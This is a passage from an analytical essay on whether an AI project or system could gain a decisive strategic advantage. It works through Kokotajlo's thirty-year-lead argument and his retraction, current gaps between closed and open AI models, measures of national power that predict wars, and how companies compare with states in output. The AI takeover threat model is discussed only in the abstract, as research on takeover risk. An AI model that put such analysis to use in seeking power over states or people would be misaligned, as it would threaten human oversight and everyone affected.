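The same commenter proposed the American invasion of Afghanistan as a real case of a thirty-year lead. Most of the serious weapons in the country dated from the war against the Soviet Union, which ended in 1989, and many had been designed much earlier. The first campaign went as one would expect from such a lead, and the Taliban lost Kabul within six weeks. But they took it back in 2021, two years after the discussion on LessWrong.

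The commenter concluded that an actor's capability can't be separated from its goals. Aircraft and sensors helped the United States defeat the Taliban's army, but were much less useful for building a government that could survive without American troops. Kokotajlo accepted the example but was not sure what it implied for AI. The United States used only a small part of its strength, so the war doesn't show the most that a thirty-year lead could achieve, but it suggests that such a lead is a better predictor of victory in battle than of lasting control.

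The thirty-year figure was for the largest countries, and Kokotajlo agreed that a smaller actor, such as Estonia, would need a longer lead. He guessed that the Estonia of 2020 could probably take over the world of 1920, but was less sure about the world of 1970.

The thirty-year claim implies a rule for how much longer the lead must be. Suppose an actor's strength is its size multiplied by the quality of its technology, and technology doubles strength every 5.6 years, as in the calculation above. An actor with a share *s* of the world's size then needs the following lead to have ten-to-one odds against everyone else:

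lead in years = 5.6 × log2(10 / s)

| Actor's share of the world's size | Lead needed at the old pace | At 10 times the pace | At 100 times the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 30 years | 3 years | 3.6 months |
| 1/1,000 | 75 years | 7.5 years | 9 months |
| 1/100,000 | 112 years | 11 years | 13 months |

Estonia's 1.3 million people would have been about 1/1,400 of the world's population in 1920, so it would have needed a lead of about 78 years. That fits Kokotajlo's guess that a hundred years would be enough and fifty might not be, but it shows only that his guesses are consistent with each other. Estonia has no fighter aircraft and imports its missiles and computer chips, so the objection about Germany's supplies applies to it even more strongly.

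Under this rule, size matters surprisingly little. An AI project with 1/100,000 of the world's resources is 25,000 times smaller than the leading state in the table, but the lead it needs is less than four times as long. If technology multiplies strength this fast, a small actor could become dangerous while its share of output or weapons was still negligible. The danger would then depend on whether it could stay far enough ahead for long enough.

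### The flaw Kokotajlo found

Kokotajlo had argued that it could. In a later review of his post, he withdrew that part of the argument and recommended leaving the post out of LessWrong's selection of the best writing from 2019. He had confused a lead measured in secret ideas with a lead measured in time. He still believed that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years would be enough during the boom.

If a leader has 300 ideas that its follower lacks, and the follower gains 100 a year, the leader is three years ahead. If progress becomes ten times as fast, the follower gains 1,000 ideas a year, and the same 300-idea lead lasts less than four months. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need a lead of 3,000 ideas.

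Whether its advantage grows that much depends on where its new ideas come from. In Kokotajlo's model, a project discovers ideas at a rate proportional to the number it can already use. If all projects keep everything secret, they follow the same path at different times. He compared two such projects to cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between the cars grows as they accelerate, but they stay three seconds apart.

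Then suppose that the leader discovers only 10% of its new ideas and takes the other 90% from published research, which the follower can also use. Kokotajlo compared this to a strong wind that provides 90% of the first car's acceleration and pushes both cars equally. The distance between the cars grows slightly, but the time between them shrinks greatly.

The model leads to a simple formula. If the leader discovers a share *h* of its new ideas itself, and general progress becomes *S* times as fast, its advantage in ideas grows by a factor of S^h. The follower gains ideas *S* times as fast, so

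new lead = old lead × S^h / S

The next table applies the formula to a project that starts three years ahead. The last row gives the lead that a large state needs under the thirty-year rule.

| Share of new ideas the leader discovers itself | Lead when progress is 10 times as fast | 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3 years | 3 years |
| 50% | 11 months | 3.6 months |
| 30% | 7 months | 6 weeks |
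| 10% | 4.5 months | 17 days |
| Lead needed | 3 years | 3.6 months |

Before the boom, the project has a tenth of the thirty-year lead it needs. If it discovers 10% of its new ideas itself, it still has only about an eighth of the required lead after a tenfold speed-up and a sixth after a hundredfold one. Kokotajlo therefore concluded that keeping a three-year lead throughout the boom would be almost as hard as turning a three-year lead into a thirty-year one in the twentieth century.

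The effect is strongest when many projects divide the research and publish their results, because each then discovers only a small part of what it uses. It weakens if one project does most of the research, or if the others also start keeping their results secret.

Kokotajlo listed some advantages that might still lengthen a lead. The leading company can lobby for rules that hinder its competitors, attract the best staff and most investment, and collect more data because it has more users. He thought these advantages would have to be very strong to outweigh the lead's automatic shrinking. He also guessed that a company doing 30% of the relevant research at the start of a boom lasting several years would probably gain a decisive strategic advantage. The table doesn't support that guess if everyone else publishes, although the company's share could rise during the boom.

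### What survived

One reviewer disagreed with Kokotajlo's recommendation and thought the post deserved inclusion, arguing that the flaw did not refute its core claim that one project could gain a decisive strategic advantage even if AI spread gradually. Kokotajlo agreed, but said the argument now led to nearly the opposite conclusion, because such an advantage automatically becomes less likely the more widely progress is spread. Both views are reasonable. The core claim is only that this could happen, and a very secretive project that did most of its own research is still a plausible case. But the original estimate of at least 30% relied on the argument he had given up, and the reviewer offered no new figure.

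Another reader suggested that leaks and spying would not speed up as much as research. Recruiting a spy or persuading an engineer to defect takes time even if research is very fast, so a leader could build up more secrets before losing them. Kokotajlo had made a similar argument in the post, that a single project could keep secrets much better than an entire economy. The Soviet Union had spies in the Manhattan Project and still needed four more years to build its first bomb. Britain tried by law to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out the designs. After the review, Kokotajlo still thought this difference in secrecy made a decisive advantage more likely than in earlier periods of fast growth, but he didn't know whether it would outweigh the shrinking of leads.

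Stolen ideas may also be hard to use. A commenter on the original post doubted that a rival who obtained the leader's source code could learn to use it as well as the leader within three years, let alone 0.3. Others replied that people would learn faster too, and that the rival's main difficulty might be lacking the infrastructure to use the code.

Years may not be the right unit for measuring a lead. A reader of the review asked whether the ability to take over depends on how many ideas the leader has that others lack. Kokotajlo thought it might, and wanted data on whether the lead needed, in years, had shrunk in proportion to the rise in ideas produced per year. If it had, the number of ideas would be the more basic measure, and the lead needed in years would have to be recalculated whenever the pace of progress changed. Nobody in the discussion had such data, and ideas are harder to count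 than years.

### Present leads in AI

Several organisations now estimate how far some AI models are behind others. They mostly compare the best closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Most of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so the estimates also give a rough idea of the American lead over China.

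The research group Epoch AI (2026) combines many tests into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026, it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Its October 2025 estimate was three months.

Government testers found longer lags. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated in April that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. The UK's AI Security Institute put leading Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*.

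The estimates also disagree on whether the gap is growing. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* notes that CAISI found a growing gap, while the index published by the testing company Artificial Analysis showed a fairly steady one. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* cites Bloomberg Intelligence, which reports that the best Chinese model scored 81.1 on the LiveBench test and Anthropic's model 83.4, a gap of 3%, down from 9% in May. But Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* gives later scores of 47 and 65 on the Artificial Analysis index, which put the best Chinese model 28% behind, and reports that the lag could grow to nine months. Converting the 3% or 28% gap into months requires knowing how fast scores on that test rise.

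The choice of tests explains part of the disagreement. DeepSeek presented V4 Pro as roughly equal to current American models, while CAISI, which also used private tests, put it closer to GPT-5, which was eight months old. A forum analysis of 17 benchmarks found open models eight to ten months behind on tests with private questions, but only four to six months behind on public ones. Developers may have trained their models on the public questions or similar ones. The lag also varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at about seven months on a test of whether models can follow the assembly of IKEA furniture from photographs.

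Even one set of scores can produce two different lags. Epoch AI describes the average gap of eight points as similar to the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. The four-month figure is shorter because it measures how long ago a closed model first reached the open model's current score, and new models often raise the best score in large jumps. The GitHub user yaroslavvb (2026) gives an example from June in *How far behind is open-source AI?*. The Chinese model GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the Artificial Analysis index, matching an American model 3.4 months older, but the best closed model already scored 60.

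These figures compare groups of developers. A single project's lead over its nearest rival is much shorter. In Epoch's table, Google was the first to score above 156, on 19 February 2026. OpenAI followed two weeks later and Anthropic eight weeks later. Rankings also change quickly. The Chinese model Kimi K3 was third in the world in July and ninth by mid-September, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026).

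If the thirty-year rule is right, a lead of four to eight months is decisive for a large state only if progress is 45 to 90 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution. A two-week lead would require progress almost 800 times as fast. AI scores are rising quickly, but ships, factories and power stations are not improving nearly that fast.

Copying helps keep leads short, as in Kokotajlo's comparison with the wind. American security agencies said in September that Chinese developers had extracted capabilities from American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. Tom's Hardware reports that American companies are making distillation harder and that Chinese developers are also losing access to rented chips. The nine-month estimate depends on such restrictions working.

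### Why a lag on tests is not a lag in usable power

A model can do well on tests without being very useful. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues make this point in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) about DeepSeek-R1, which alarmed investors in January 2025. They write that nobody used it for economically valuable work. By contrast, they write, the newer GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the programming tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow so fast. If they are right, open models were much further behind in practical use in early 2025 than their scores suggested.

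A developer can be only a few months behind on tests and still have far less revenue than a competitor. Z.ai, which makes the GLM models, had revenue of 105 million dollars in 2025, according to CAISI's July assessment of GLM-5.2 (CAISI 2026). Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's annualized revenue above 65 billion dollars in August 2026, about 600 times as much. Z.ai's revenue has been doubling every year, but even at twice the 2025 figure, Anthropic's would be about 300 times as large, a gap of about eight doublings. The revenue gap exaggerates the difference in use, because other companies can run Z.ai's open models without paying it.

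The number of chips also matters. Suppose a follower matches the leader's model after four months but has only a tenth as many chips, so it can run only a tenth as many copies. If its stock of chips doubles every year, it needs another 3.3 years to run as many copies as the leader runs now. A lower price can make up for some of this gap. CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro cheaper than a comparable small American model in five of seven tests, so for some tasks a buyer could get more work done with the weaker model.

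Armed forces also take years to adopt new AI, and Kokotajlo's thirty-year claim was about states that were ahead in ships, aircraft, industry and much else. A lead in AI alone would become a broad lead like this only if AI sped up research and production in those other fields, and how much it would do so is very uncertain. In his discussion with Kokotajlo, Davidson guessed that if AI rapidly improved itself, a six-month lead might be like having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He considered this a much bigger advantage than the United States had held over China in the past seventy years. If AI did not improve itself this quickly, a six-month lead might bring little more than a better product.

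Published estimates could also miss the lead that matters most, because they are mainly based on models that companies have released. Kokotajlo expected the leading companies to "go quiet" early in the boom and keep their innovations to themselves. A company that did this would fall in the public rankings even as its real lead grew.

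## Which measures have predicted the winners of wars between states

Wars between states offer more evidence than three conquests or a thought experiment about the world of thirty years earlier. States have fought about a hundred wars against each other since 1816. Political scientists have collected figures on the population, industry and armed forces of both sides, so they can check which measures, taken at the start of a war, would have predicted the winner.

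### The Composite Index

Scholars have most often used the Composite Index of National Capability, or CINC, which grew out of work that J. David Singer and two colleagues published in 1972. The current data set, Correlates of War's *National Material Capabilities (v7.0)*, runs from 1816 to 2022 and covers six quantities for each state: total population, urban population, iron and steel production, energy consumption, military spending and military personnel. A state's CINC score is its average share of the world total across these six quantities.

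The scores of two invented countries show how this works.

| Share of the world total | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| Total population | 20% | 2% |
| Urban population | 12% | 4% |
| Iron and steel | 5% | 15% |
| Energy | 8% | 15% |
| Military spending | 5% | 14% |
| Military personnel | 10% | 4% |
| CINC score | 10% | 9% |

Country A scores higher, although Country B makes three times as much steel and spends nearly three times as much on its armed forces. Half of the score comes from counting people, whether peasants, city dwellers or soldiers, and no part of it directly measures how productive they are. The index also mixes economic output with military capacity, so we can't learn much from its successes and failures about which of the two is the better measure.

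*Assessing the Power of Nations* (Fisunoglu, Kang and colleagues, 2021) calls CINC the least effective of the measures it compares. China overtook the United States on this index in 1995 and now scores far higher. The index also greatly exaggerated the strength of the Soviet Union, which devoted a huge share of its economy to its armed forces. A country's score can change just because other countries join or leave the list of states.

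A single wrong figure can also greatly distort a country's score. An early version of the data listed Russia as having 15.2 million soldiers in 2000 instead of 1.004 million. When Correlates of War corrected the typing error, Russia's score fell from 0.11 to 0.05.

### Net resources

Beckley (2018), in *The Power of Nations*, argues that measures like CINC and GDP count a country's resources without subtracting what it needs at home. A government has to feed, police and defend its people before it can use anything against a rival. Nobody has figures for all these costs for enough countries and years, so Beckley approximates net resources by multiplying GDP by GDP per person.

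Suppose two countries each produce a trillion dollars a year, one with 50 million people and the other with 500 million. If it costs 1,500 dollars a year to support and govern each person, the smaller country has 925 billion dollars left and the larger one 250 billion, a ratio of 3.7 to 1. Beckley's formula multiplies GDP by GDP per person, which is 20,000 dollars in the smaller country and 2,000 in the larger one, so it gives a ratio of 10 to 1.

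The formula penalises the populous country more than plain subtraction does because Beckley also uses income per person as a sign of efficiency. He reasons that countries with productive workers and good research institutes usually get more fighting power out of the same budget. That is plausible, but including efficiency means that the formula does not strictly measure spare resources.

Net resources, or GDP times GDP per person, equal GDP squared divided by population. Between countries with equal populations, a twofold lead in GDP is therefore a fourfold lead in net resources, and using net resources in the contest function with m = 1 gives the same odds as using GDP with m = 2. Squaring GDP also magnifies errors in it. Switching from market exchange rates to purchasing-power parity roughly doubles China's output and so roughly quadruples its net resources.

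By this formula, an actor that was gradually taking over the poorer half of the world could look weaker after every conquest. Suppose the country of 50 million people in the example takes over another 50 million who produce only 50 billion dollars a year in total. Its GDP rises by 5% but its population doubles, so its net resources fall by 45%. The lower figure may be right if the new subjects cost more to govern than they yield, but a conqueror does not have to look after them as well as a government looks after its own citizens.

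### What Beckley's tests found

Beckley compared net resources with GDP and CINC in three ways. He studied long rivalries between great powers, counted how often the side with more of each quantity won wars and disputes, and reran earlier scholars' statistical studies with his measure in place of theirs. Reardon (2019), in *H-Diplo/ISSF Article Review 122*, finds the historical rivalries by far the most revealing.

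Britain defeated China in the Opium Wars of 1839–1842 and 1856–1860, though China looked stronger by both GDP and CINC. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimates that China's output in 1870 was still nearly twice Britain's, but its income per person was only a sixth as high. Multiplying output by income per person gives Britain about three times China's net resources, the same figure Beckley reports. His measure also does better than GDP and CINC for Russia and Germany before the First World War, for Japan and China, and for the United States and the Soviet Union.

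The measures differ on the Soviet Union's trend as well as its level. By GDP and CINC, it appeared to be reaching new heights during the Cold War, while its net resources were in long-term decline compared with America's. It spent 2 to 3% of its GDP on military research but was a generation or more behind in 15 of the 20 most important military technologies.

These cases are a weak test of prediction, because Beckley knew who had won each rivalry when he proposed the measure. He also compared measures across many wars and disputes, which left less room for picking favourable examples. He took the disputes from a standard list of occasions when one state threatened, displayed or used military force against another. For each measure, he counted the side with the higher score as the stronger. The stronger side prevailed in 70% of disputes when he measured strength by net resources, and in 64%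 when he used either GDP or CINC.

All three measures predict winners better than a coin toss, which would be right half the time. Beckley's measure reduces the errors from 36 in every hundred disputes to 30. Reardon considers this gain important but modest, given that Beckley calls the older measures logically unsound. Reardon suspects that most of the gain comes from disputes involving Russia or China, which are large and were relatively poor. In other disputes, GDP may do just as well.

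The gap is small partly because the measures usually agree on which side is stronger. If they disagreed in 20 of every 100 disputes, a 6-point difference would mean that net resources predicted the winner in 13 of those 20 and GDP in seven. Net resources could therefore be much more accurate than GDP when the two disagree, but Reardon's review does not report how often they do.

### Wars, battles and the attacker's advantage

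In *The Power of Nations Code*, the blogger thirdwave uses Beckley's public data to examine wars separately from lesser disputes. The analysis covers 141 pairs of countries that fought each other, leaving out countries that joined later and wars without a winner. Differences in net resources explain about 26% of the variation in who won, compared with 12% for GDP and 7% for CINC. The side with more net resources won 76% of the time.

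Net resources correctly predicted the winner in 107 cases, but always picking the country that started the war would have been right in 99, or 70%. Breaking the results down by the attacker's strength shows that resources still mattered a great deal.

| Attacker's net resources | Pairs | Attacker won |
|---|---|---|
| Greater than the defender's | 99 | 82 (83%) |
| Smaller than the defender's | 42 | 17 (40%) |
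| All | 141 | 99 (70%) |

An attacker with more net resources than its opponent was about twice as likely to win as one with fewer. But weaker attackers still won 40% of the time. Either they knew something about their chances that the measure leaves out, such as the quality of their generals or the enemy's other problems, or they wanted something small enough that the defender would concede it.

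Battles are even harder to predict from the size of the forces. *Measuring Military Might* (The Wilson Quarterly, 2010) summarises Beckley's study of 381 battles since 1900, in which military budgets, numbers of soldiers and stocks of equipment predicted the winner no better than a coin toss. The best single predictor was income per person. In most battles both sides have already brought up an army, so the quality of the troops can matter more than the size of the country behind them. Size matters more over a whole war, because the larger country can replace its losses and fight again, so Beckley's later measure includes size as well.

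### Weapons and a score learned from past disputes

The political scientist Mark Souva thinks measures like CINC go wrong because they count what a country might turn into military power instead of the weapons it has. In *Material military power* (2023), he builds a measure covering 1865 to 2019, mainly from major naval, air and land weapons, nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. This is a much purer measure of military capacity than CINC, since having many people and steelworks adds little to a country's score if it has few weapons.

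That should help predict who wins short wars, but in a war of several years, a measure of weapons at the start leaves out most of what the two sides will fight with. Beckley's results for battles are another reason for caution, since stocks of equipment were among the quantities that failed to predict who won.

In *Replication Data for: Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Brenton Kenkel and Robert Carroll describe the usual way of comparing two countries, one side's CINC score as a share of both sides' total, as "barely better than random guessing". They instead trained an ensemble of machine-learning models on past disputes and the same six quantities that go into CINC. The resulting Dispute Outcome Expectations (DOE) score gives the probability of each outcome of a dispute between two particular countries. They report that it predicts outcomes an order of magnitude better than the CINC share.

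The tenfold gain must be in how much each method improves on guessing, because no method can be right ten times as often as one that is already right half the time. Guessing also means something different in Kenkel and Carroll's test than in Beckley's. Most militarised disputes end with neither side winning, so a forecaster who always predicts a stalemate will usually be right, and CINC improves little on that. Beckley asked which side prevailed, where the natural comparison is a coin toss. CINC could therefore be right in 64% of his disputes and still add almost nothing to guessing in theirs.

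The DOE score uses the same raw data as CINC, so CINC's poor results come largely from averaging. A large population may help a country that also has steel and energy but do little for one that has neither, yet an average adds the same amount for it in both cases. The DOE score also rates pairs of countries instead of giving each country a single strength, so it could in principle represent a case where A usually beats B, B usually beats C, and C usually beats A.

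Choosing a different measure can also reverse a study's conclusion about war. When Kenkel and Carroll repeated a 2008 study with their score, they found, unlike the original study, that conflict is always most likely when the stronger state is the one that benefits least from the existing arrangement. In 18 other studies, using the new score usually improved the fit.

Scholars cannot safely use the DOE score to explain why states win disputes, because Kenkel and Carroll built it from the outcomes of past disputes. If Vietnam tends to win because it is unusually determined, the models may associate its mix of people, steel and soldiers with winning and give it a high score. Explaining Vietnam's victories by that score would be partly circular, because the victories helped produce the score. Counts of weapons taken before a war avoid this problem because they don't depend on who wins.

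This circularity matters less for forecasting, where researchers can fit a model to past outcomes as long as it also predicts the outcomes of disputes left out of the fitting. But the models can learn only from disputes like those in the data, and none of those was a takeover of the world, so it is hard to use the models to measure an actor's ability to achieve one.

Measures of technology are also becoming available. Hariri and Wingender's *A new data set on arms technology adoption* tracks which of 29 arms technologies, from small arms to armed drones, each country had between 1816 and 2023, and gives each country an overall level. Researchers could use such data to test something close to Kokotajlo's claim about leads in years. They could check how often the side whose weapons were ten or thirty years ahead won, and whether its lead made up for being smaller.

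### How much a government can mobilise

Multiplying GDP by GDP per person treats people in poor countries as mainly a burden. A. F. K. Organski and Jacek Kugler rejected this view in *The War Ledger* (1980). They thought GDP should be weighted by how well a government can extract resources from its society, which they judged mainly by the taxes it collected.

One measure multiplies a country's GDP by the ratio of the taxes its government collects to the taxes one would expect from a similar economy. Suppose two countries each have a GDP of 100, and governments of similar economies usually collect 20 in taxes. If one government collects 30 and the other 15, their weights are 1.5 and 0.75. The first country's weighted GDP is then 150, twice the second's 75, although their unweighted GDPs are equal.

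Fisunoglu and colleagues, who include Kugler himself, admit that this measure works only between countries with similar economies, such as Britain and Germany but not the United States and China. Their newer version estimates the most that each government could collect, measures how close it comes to that limit, and combines the result with life expectancy. China's output, weighted this way, nearly equalled America's around 2019, partly because the American weight fell after 2010. The United States was still well ahead on Beckley's measure.

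Their main evidence that poverty does not prevent mobilisation is North Vietnam, which defeated the far richer South Vietnam. Beckley treats the American failure in Vietnam as an exception, but it is an awkward one. The United States had a much larger economy than North Vietnam, better weapons and a far higher income per person, so every measure of resources would have predicted an American victory.

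However, taxes are an imperfect sign of what a government can demand in wartime. A state may tax little because it has never needed more, or collect a lot but have to spend nearly all of it on pensions. A measure of peacetime extraction also cannot show how people will behave when the government asks them to risk their lives.

### Tactics, training and commitment

The political scientist Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that how armies fight often matters more than how many soldiers or how much equipment they have. Since about 1900, artillery and machine guns have been able to destroy almost anything that stays in the open. Armies survive by spreading out, using cover, moving in small groups while other troops fire at the enemy, and keeping reserves well behind the front. Biddle calls these methods the modern system. Many armies never learn them, because they require well-trained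 soldiers and junior officers who can make decisions on their own.

One of his cases is Operation Goodwood, a British attack in Normandy in July 1944. The British had far more tanks and almost complete control of the air, and bombers pounded the German positions first. But the German defences were many miles deep, and the British armour advanced without enough infantry to clear the villages and woods. The British lost hundreds of tanks in three days and did not break through. Anyone comparing the two sides' tanks and aircraft would have expected the British to do much better.

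When Beckley compared countries with similar incomes per person, the supposed advantages of democracy and Western culture disappeared, and democracies even seemed to fight worse. Rich countries can afford long training and have educated recruits, so income per person may already reflect a good part of the skill that Biddle describes. It can't reflect all of it, because Britain was not poorer than Germany in 1944, and an army can improve its tactics during a war while the country's income stays the same.

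The military historian Phillips O'Brien argues more broadly in *War and Power* (reviewed in The Bulwark's *Why War Still Surprises*) that it is profoundly misleading to count guns, ships and soldiers and treat the total as power. Most Western analysts did more or less that before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. General Mark Milley, then the highest-ranking American officer, told Congress that Kyiv would fall within 72 hours and that 15,000 Ukrainians and 4,000 Russians would die.

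Measuring output instead of weapons would not have corrected the mistake. In 2021, Russia's GDP was about nine times Ukraine's and its income per person about two and a half times as high, so Beckley's formula gave Russia a score more than twenty times Ukraine's. O'Brien had disagreed with the consensus at the time, pointing to weaknesses in the Russian army and strengths in Ukraine that others overlooked. His correct judgement shows that some of the relevant information was available before the war but missing from the numbers, though one case doesn't prove that his method is reliable.

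O'Brien still considers economics important, because he sees the ability to make advanced equipment in large numbers as the base of a state's power and armed forces as only an imperfect reflection of it. In the naval race that followed the launch of the *Dreadnought*, only Germany and the United States had the industry to compete with Britain. France and Russia could not keep up, although they had the second and third largest navies in 1900. Similarly, Ukraine made hardly any drones when the full-scale war began but was making millions by 2024.

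O'Brien adds to this base a country's leadership, its allies and its society's commitment to the war. He offers no formula for combining these factors, and doubts that anybody can reliably predict how a war will end. Commitment is particularly hard to measure in advance. An observer in 1965 could have counted the aircraft on both sides of the Vietnam War, but could not have known how many deaths each side would accept. The war killed about 58,000 Americans and, according to The Bulwark, some 1.1 million of their enemies, but the side with the heavier losses was willing to keep fighting.

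### Output in the Second World War

Allies mattered most clearly in the Second World War, when the balance of output changed several times because countries entered or left the war. The economic historian Mark Harrison estimated the GDP of the great powers in constant prices. The ratios below are calculated from his figures. They exclude colonies and occupied countries, and count Austria with Germany.

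| Output in | Countries compared | Approximate ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1938 | Britain and France to Germany | 1.3 to 1 |
| 1940 | Britain to Germany and Italy | 0.6 to 1 |
| 1942 | United States, Britain and Soviet Union to Germany, Italy and Japan | 2.4 to 1 |
| 1944 | United States, Britain and Soviet Union to Germany and Japan | 3.4 to 1 |

Early in the Second World War, neither economic output nor a count of equipment predicted the winner. Britain and France produced more than Germany and had more tanks in the west, but Germany defeated France in six weeks in 1940. The German army used its tanks better and attacked where the French did not expect it, which fits Biddle's argument.

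The fall of France left Britain facing Germany and Italy, whose combined output was nearly twice its own, though its empire made up some of the difference. Then Germany attacked the Soviet Union, Japan attacked the United States, and Germany declared war on the United States. By 1942, the Allies had a large lead in output and enough time to use it. They could replace ships, aircraft and tanks faster than the Axis could destroy them, and good German tactics only delayed the Axis defeat.

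If output measures strength, a ratio of 2.4 to 1 gives the Axis a 29% chance of winning at m = 1 and 15% at m = 2. The 15% matches Kokotajlo's rating of the Axis powers of 1941, but he compared the Axis with the rest of the world instead of three countries, so the match doesn't confirm either figure. Still, it is consistent with the idea that a moderate advantage in output matters more in a long war than the simple ratio implies.

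The war between Germany and the Soviet Union is harder for Beckley's measure to explain. In 1938, the two countries had almost equal GDP, but the Soviet Union had well over twice as many people, so Germany had about 2.3 times the Soviet Union's net resources by his measure. After the invasion, the Soviet Union lost much of its industry and farmland, and by 1942 its output was only about two thirds of Germany's. It still made more than twice as many tanks as Germany that year, by spending around three fifths of its output on the war and concentrating on a few simple designs.

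The Americans sent the Soviet Union food, trucks and other supplies, and Germany also had to keep forces in the west and the Mediterranean and defend its cities from bombing. But the Soviet Union still did most of the fighting against the German army, which should have been impossible if a poor population were mainly a burden. Organski and Kugler's emphasis on mobilisation explains this better. Russia had also been poor and populous in the First World War, but the Tsar's government could not keep its cities fed, and the country collapsed into revolution. Russia's income per person differed less between the two wars than how much its government could demand from the population.

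O'Brien expects industrial capacity to decide a long war even today. He thinks the United States might win a war over Taiwan quickly, but that China's enormous manufacturing industry would give it a growing advantage as the fighting continued. If he is right, Souva's measure of weapons would better predict the first weeks of a war and output the later years, so forecasters would first have to guess how long the war will last.

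### Wars that states chose to fight

All these results come from wars that were fought, but a government that expects to be crushed often gives in without fighting. In 1940, Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania let in Soviet troops without a war, and the Soviet Union annexed them. Lists of wars omit such cases, in which size decided the outcome, and more often include conflicts in which both sides saw a chance of winning. Measures of strength therefore predict the outcomes of wars less well than they would predict the outcomes of all conflicts of interest.

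A measure can also look more predictive than it is because attackers choose weak targets and good moments. A strong country may win most of its wars partly because it avoids the ones it would lose. The United States could decide not to invade North Korea, but an actor that wanted lasting control over everybody would eventually have to subdue even its most difficult opponents.

Most of the wars also had limited aims. In the First Opium War, Britain wanted trading rights, an indemnity and Hong Kong, and China could grant all of these and remain independent. Three times China's net resources might have been far too little for Britain to govern the country. Japan's experience suggests this, because it was richer per person than China, had a much better army and won most of the large battles after it invaded in 1937, but failed to subdue the country in eight years. Its garrisons often controlled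 little beyond the cities and railways. A measure that correctly predicts who wins a border war may therefore be of little use for predicting a conquest.

Wars for more ambitious aims are rare, and large states started them. Germany, Italy and Japan together produced about 30% of the output of the six main powers in 1942, and even they did not have a joint plan to rule the whole world. Their share was about 30,000 times the share that the AI project in the 2019 exchange started with. We can infer little about a contest at 100,000 to 1 from who tends to win when one side is two or five times as strong as the other, because at such extreme ratios a small change in *m* alters the chance of winning by orders of magnitude. The records also include only states, so they would omit Cortés even if they went back to 1519, and would omit a company or an AI system that fought a state today.

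## How the measures apply to companies

The war records contain no modern companies, so putting a company on the same scale as a state requires measuring both by the same rules. Many popular comparisons instead set a company's revenue or market value beside a country's GDP, either of which makes the company look much larger than it is.

### Revenue against value added

Alphabet, which owns Google, had revenue of 402.8 billion dollars in 2025, according to Alphabet's *Information about Segments and Geographic Areas*. Pakistan, a country of roughly 250 million people, had a GDP of about 410 billion dollars in the year to June 2025. But revenue overstates Alphabet's economic output, because it includes the value of everything Alphabet bought from others, such as electricity, the phones that factories assemble for it, and the search traffic it pays Apple for.

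A company's accounts don't usually state its value added, but it can be approximated by adding three figures:

value added = pay + operating profit + depreciation

Depreciation is the value that buildings and machines lose during the year. Accountants subtract it when they calculate profit, but GDP is measured before depreciation, so it has to be added back here.

| Alphabet, 2025 | Billion dollars |
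|---|---|
| Operating profit | 129 |
| Pay in Google Services (search, advertising, YouTube) | 45 |
| Pay in Google Cloud, if unchanged from 2024 | 21 |
| Depreciation, approximate | 21 |
| Pay of all other staff | 0 to 26 |
| Value added | 216 to 242 |

The range in the fifth row is wide because the smaller businesses and the head office had total costs of about 26 billion dollars, and an unknown part of that was pay. Even at the top of the range, Alphabet's value added was 60% of its revenue. That was a little over half of Pakistan's GDP and about the same as Ukraine's, which was around 210 billion dollars.

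Statistical offices would calculate a higher figure, because they treat research as an investment and add its cost to a company's output. Adding the roughly 60 billion dollars that Alphabet spent on research and development in 2025 would raise its value added to between 275 and 300 billion. But a dollar buys about four times as much in Pakistan as in the United States, so Pakistan's lead in actual goods and services is much larger than its lead in dollars. For buying AI chips, which cost about the same everywhere, the relevant figures are those at market exchange rates.

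The gap between revenue and value added is far wider at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. It had revenue of 33.2 billion dollars in the first nine months of 2026. Its staff cost 4.8 billion over the same period, according to TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000*. It made an operating loss of 693 million dollars in the first half of the year, according to a report quoted in Tsai's *Anthropic S-1* (2026), and another of 567 million in the third quarter, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*. Its value added before depreciation was therefore about 3.5 billion dollars, a tenth of its revenue. At that pace, its value added over a full year would be smaller than Fiji's economy.

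Most of the difference goes to the companies that own the computers. Anthropic spent nearly 10 billion dollars on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter, out of revenue of 17 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Much of that money became revenue for Amazon and Google. Adding Anthropic's revenue to Google's to measure the size of the AI industry therefore counts Anthropic's payments to Google twice.

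Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that Anthropic used at least 5.9 billion dollars' worth of computing for training, research and internal use of its models in the first half of 2026. Counting this computing as investment would more than triple Anthropic's value added for those six months, from about 2.4 to 8.3 billion dollars.

### Market value

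A company's market value, the price of all its shares, reflects what investors expect it to earn over decades, while GDP measures what a country produces in a year. Comparing the two mixes a stock with a flow. *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* (Singh and Reuel, 2025) makes this common mistake when it states that Google, Amazon and OpenAI have valuations above the GDP of many small countries. Anthropic hopes for a valuation of about 1.5 trillion dollars when it first sells shares to the public. That is close to what Indonesia, with about 285 million people, produces in a year, but more than 300 times the value Anthropic adds in a year at its recent pace.

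Market value can distort a company's accounts. Anthropic reported a net loss of 80.7 billion dollars for the first half of 2026, but it had not spent 72.4 billion of this. That part was an accounting adjustment made because the company had become more valuable.

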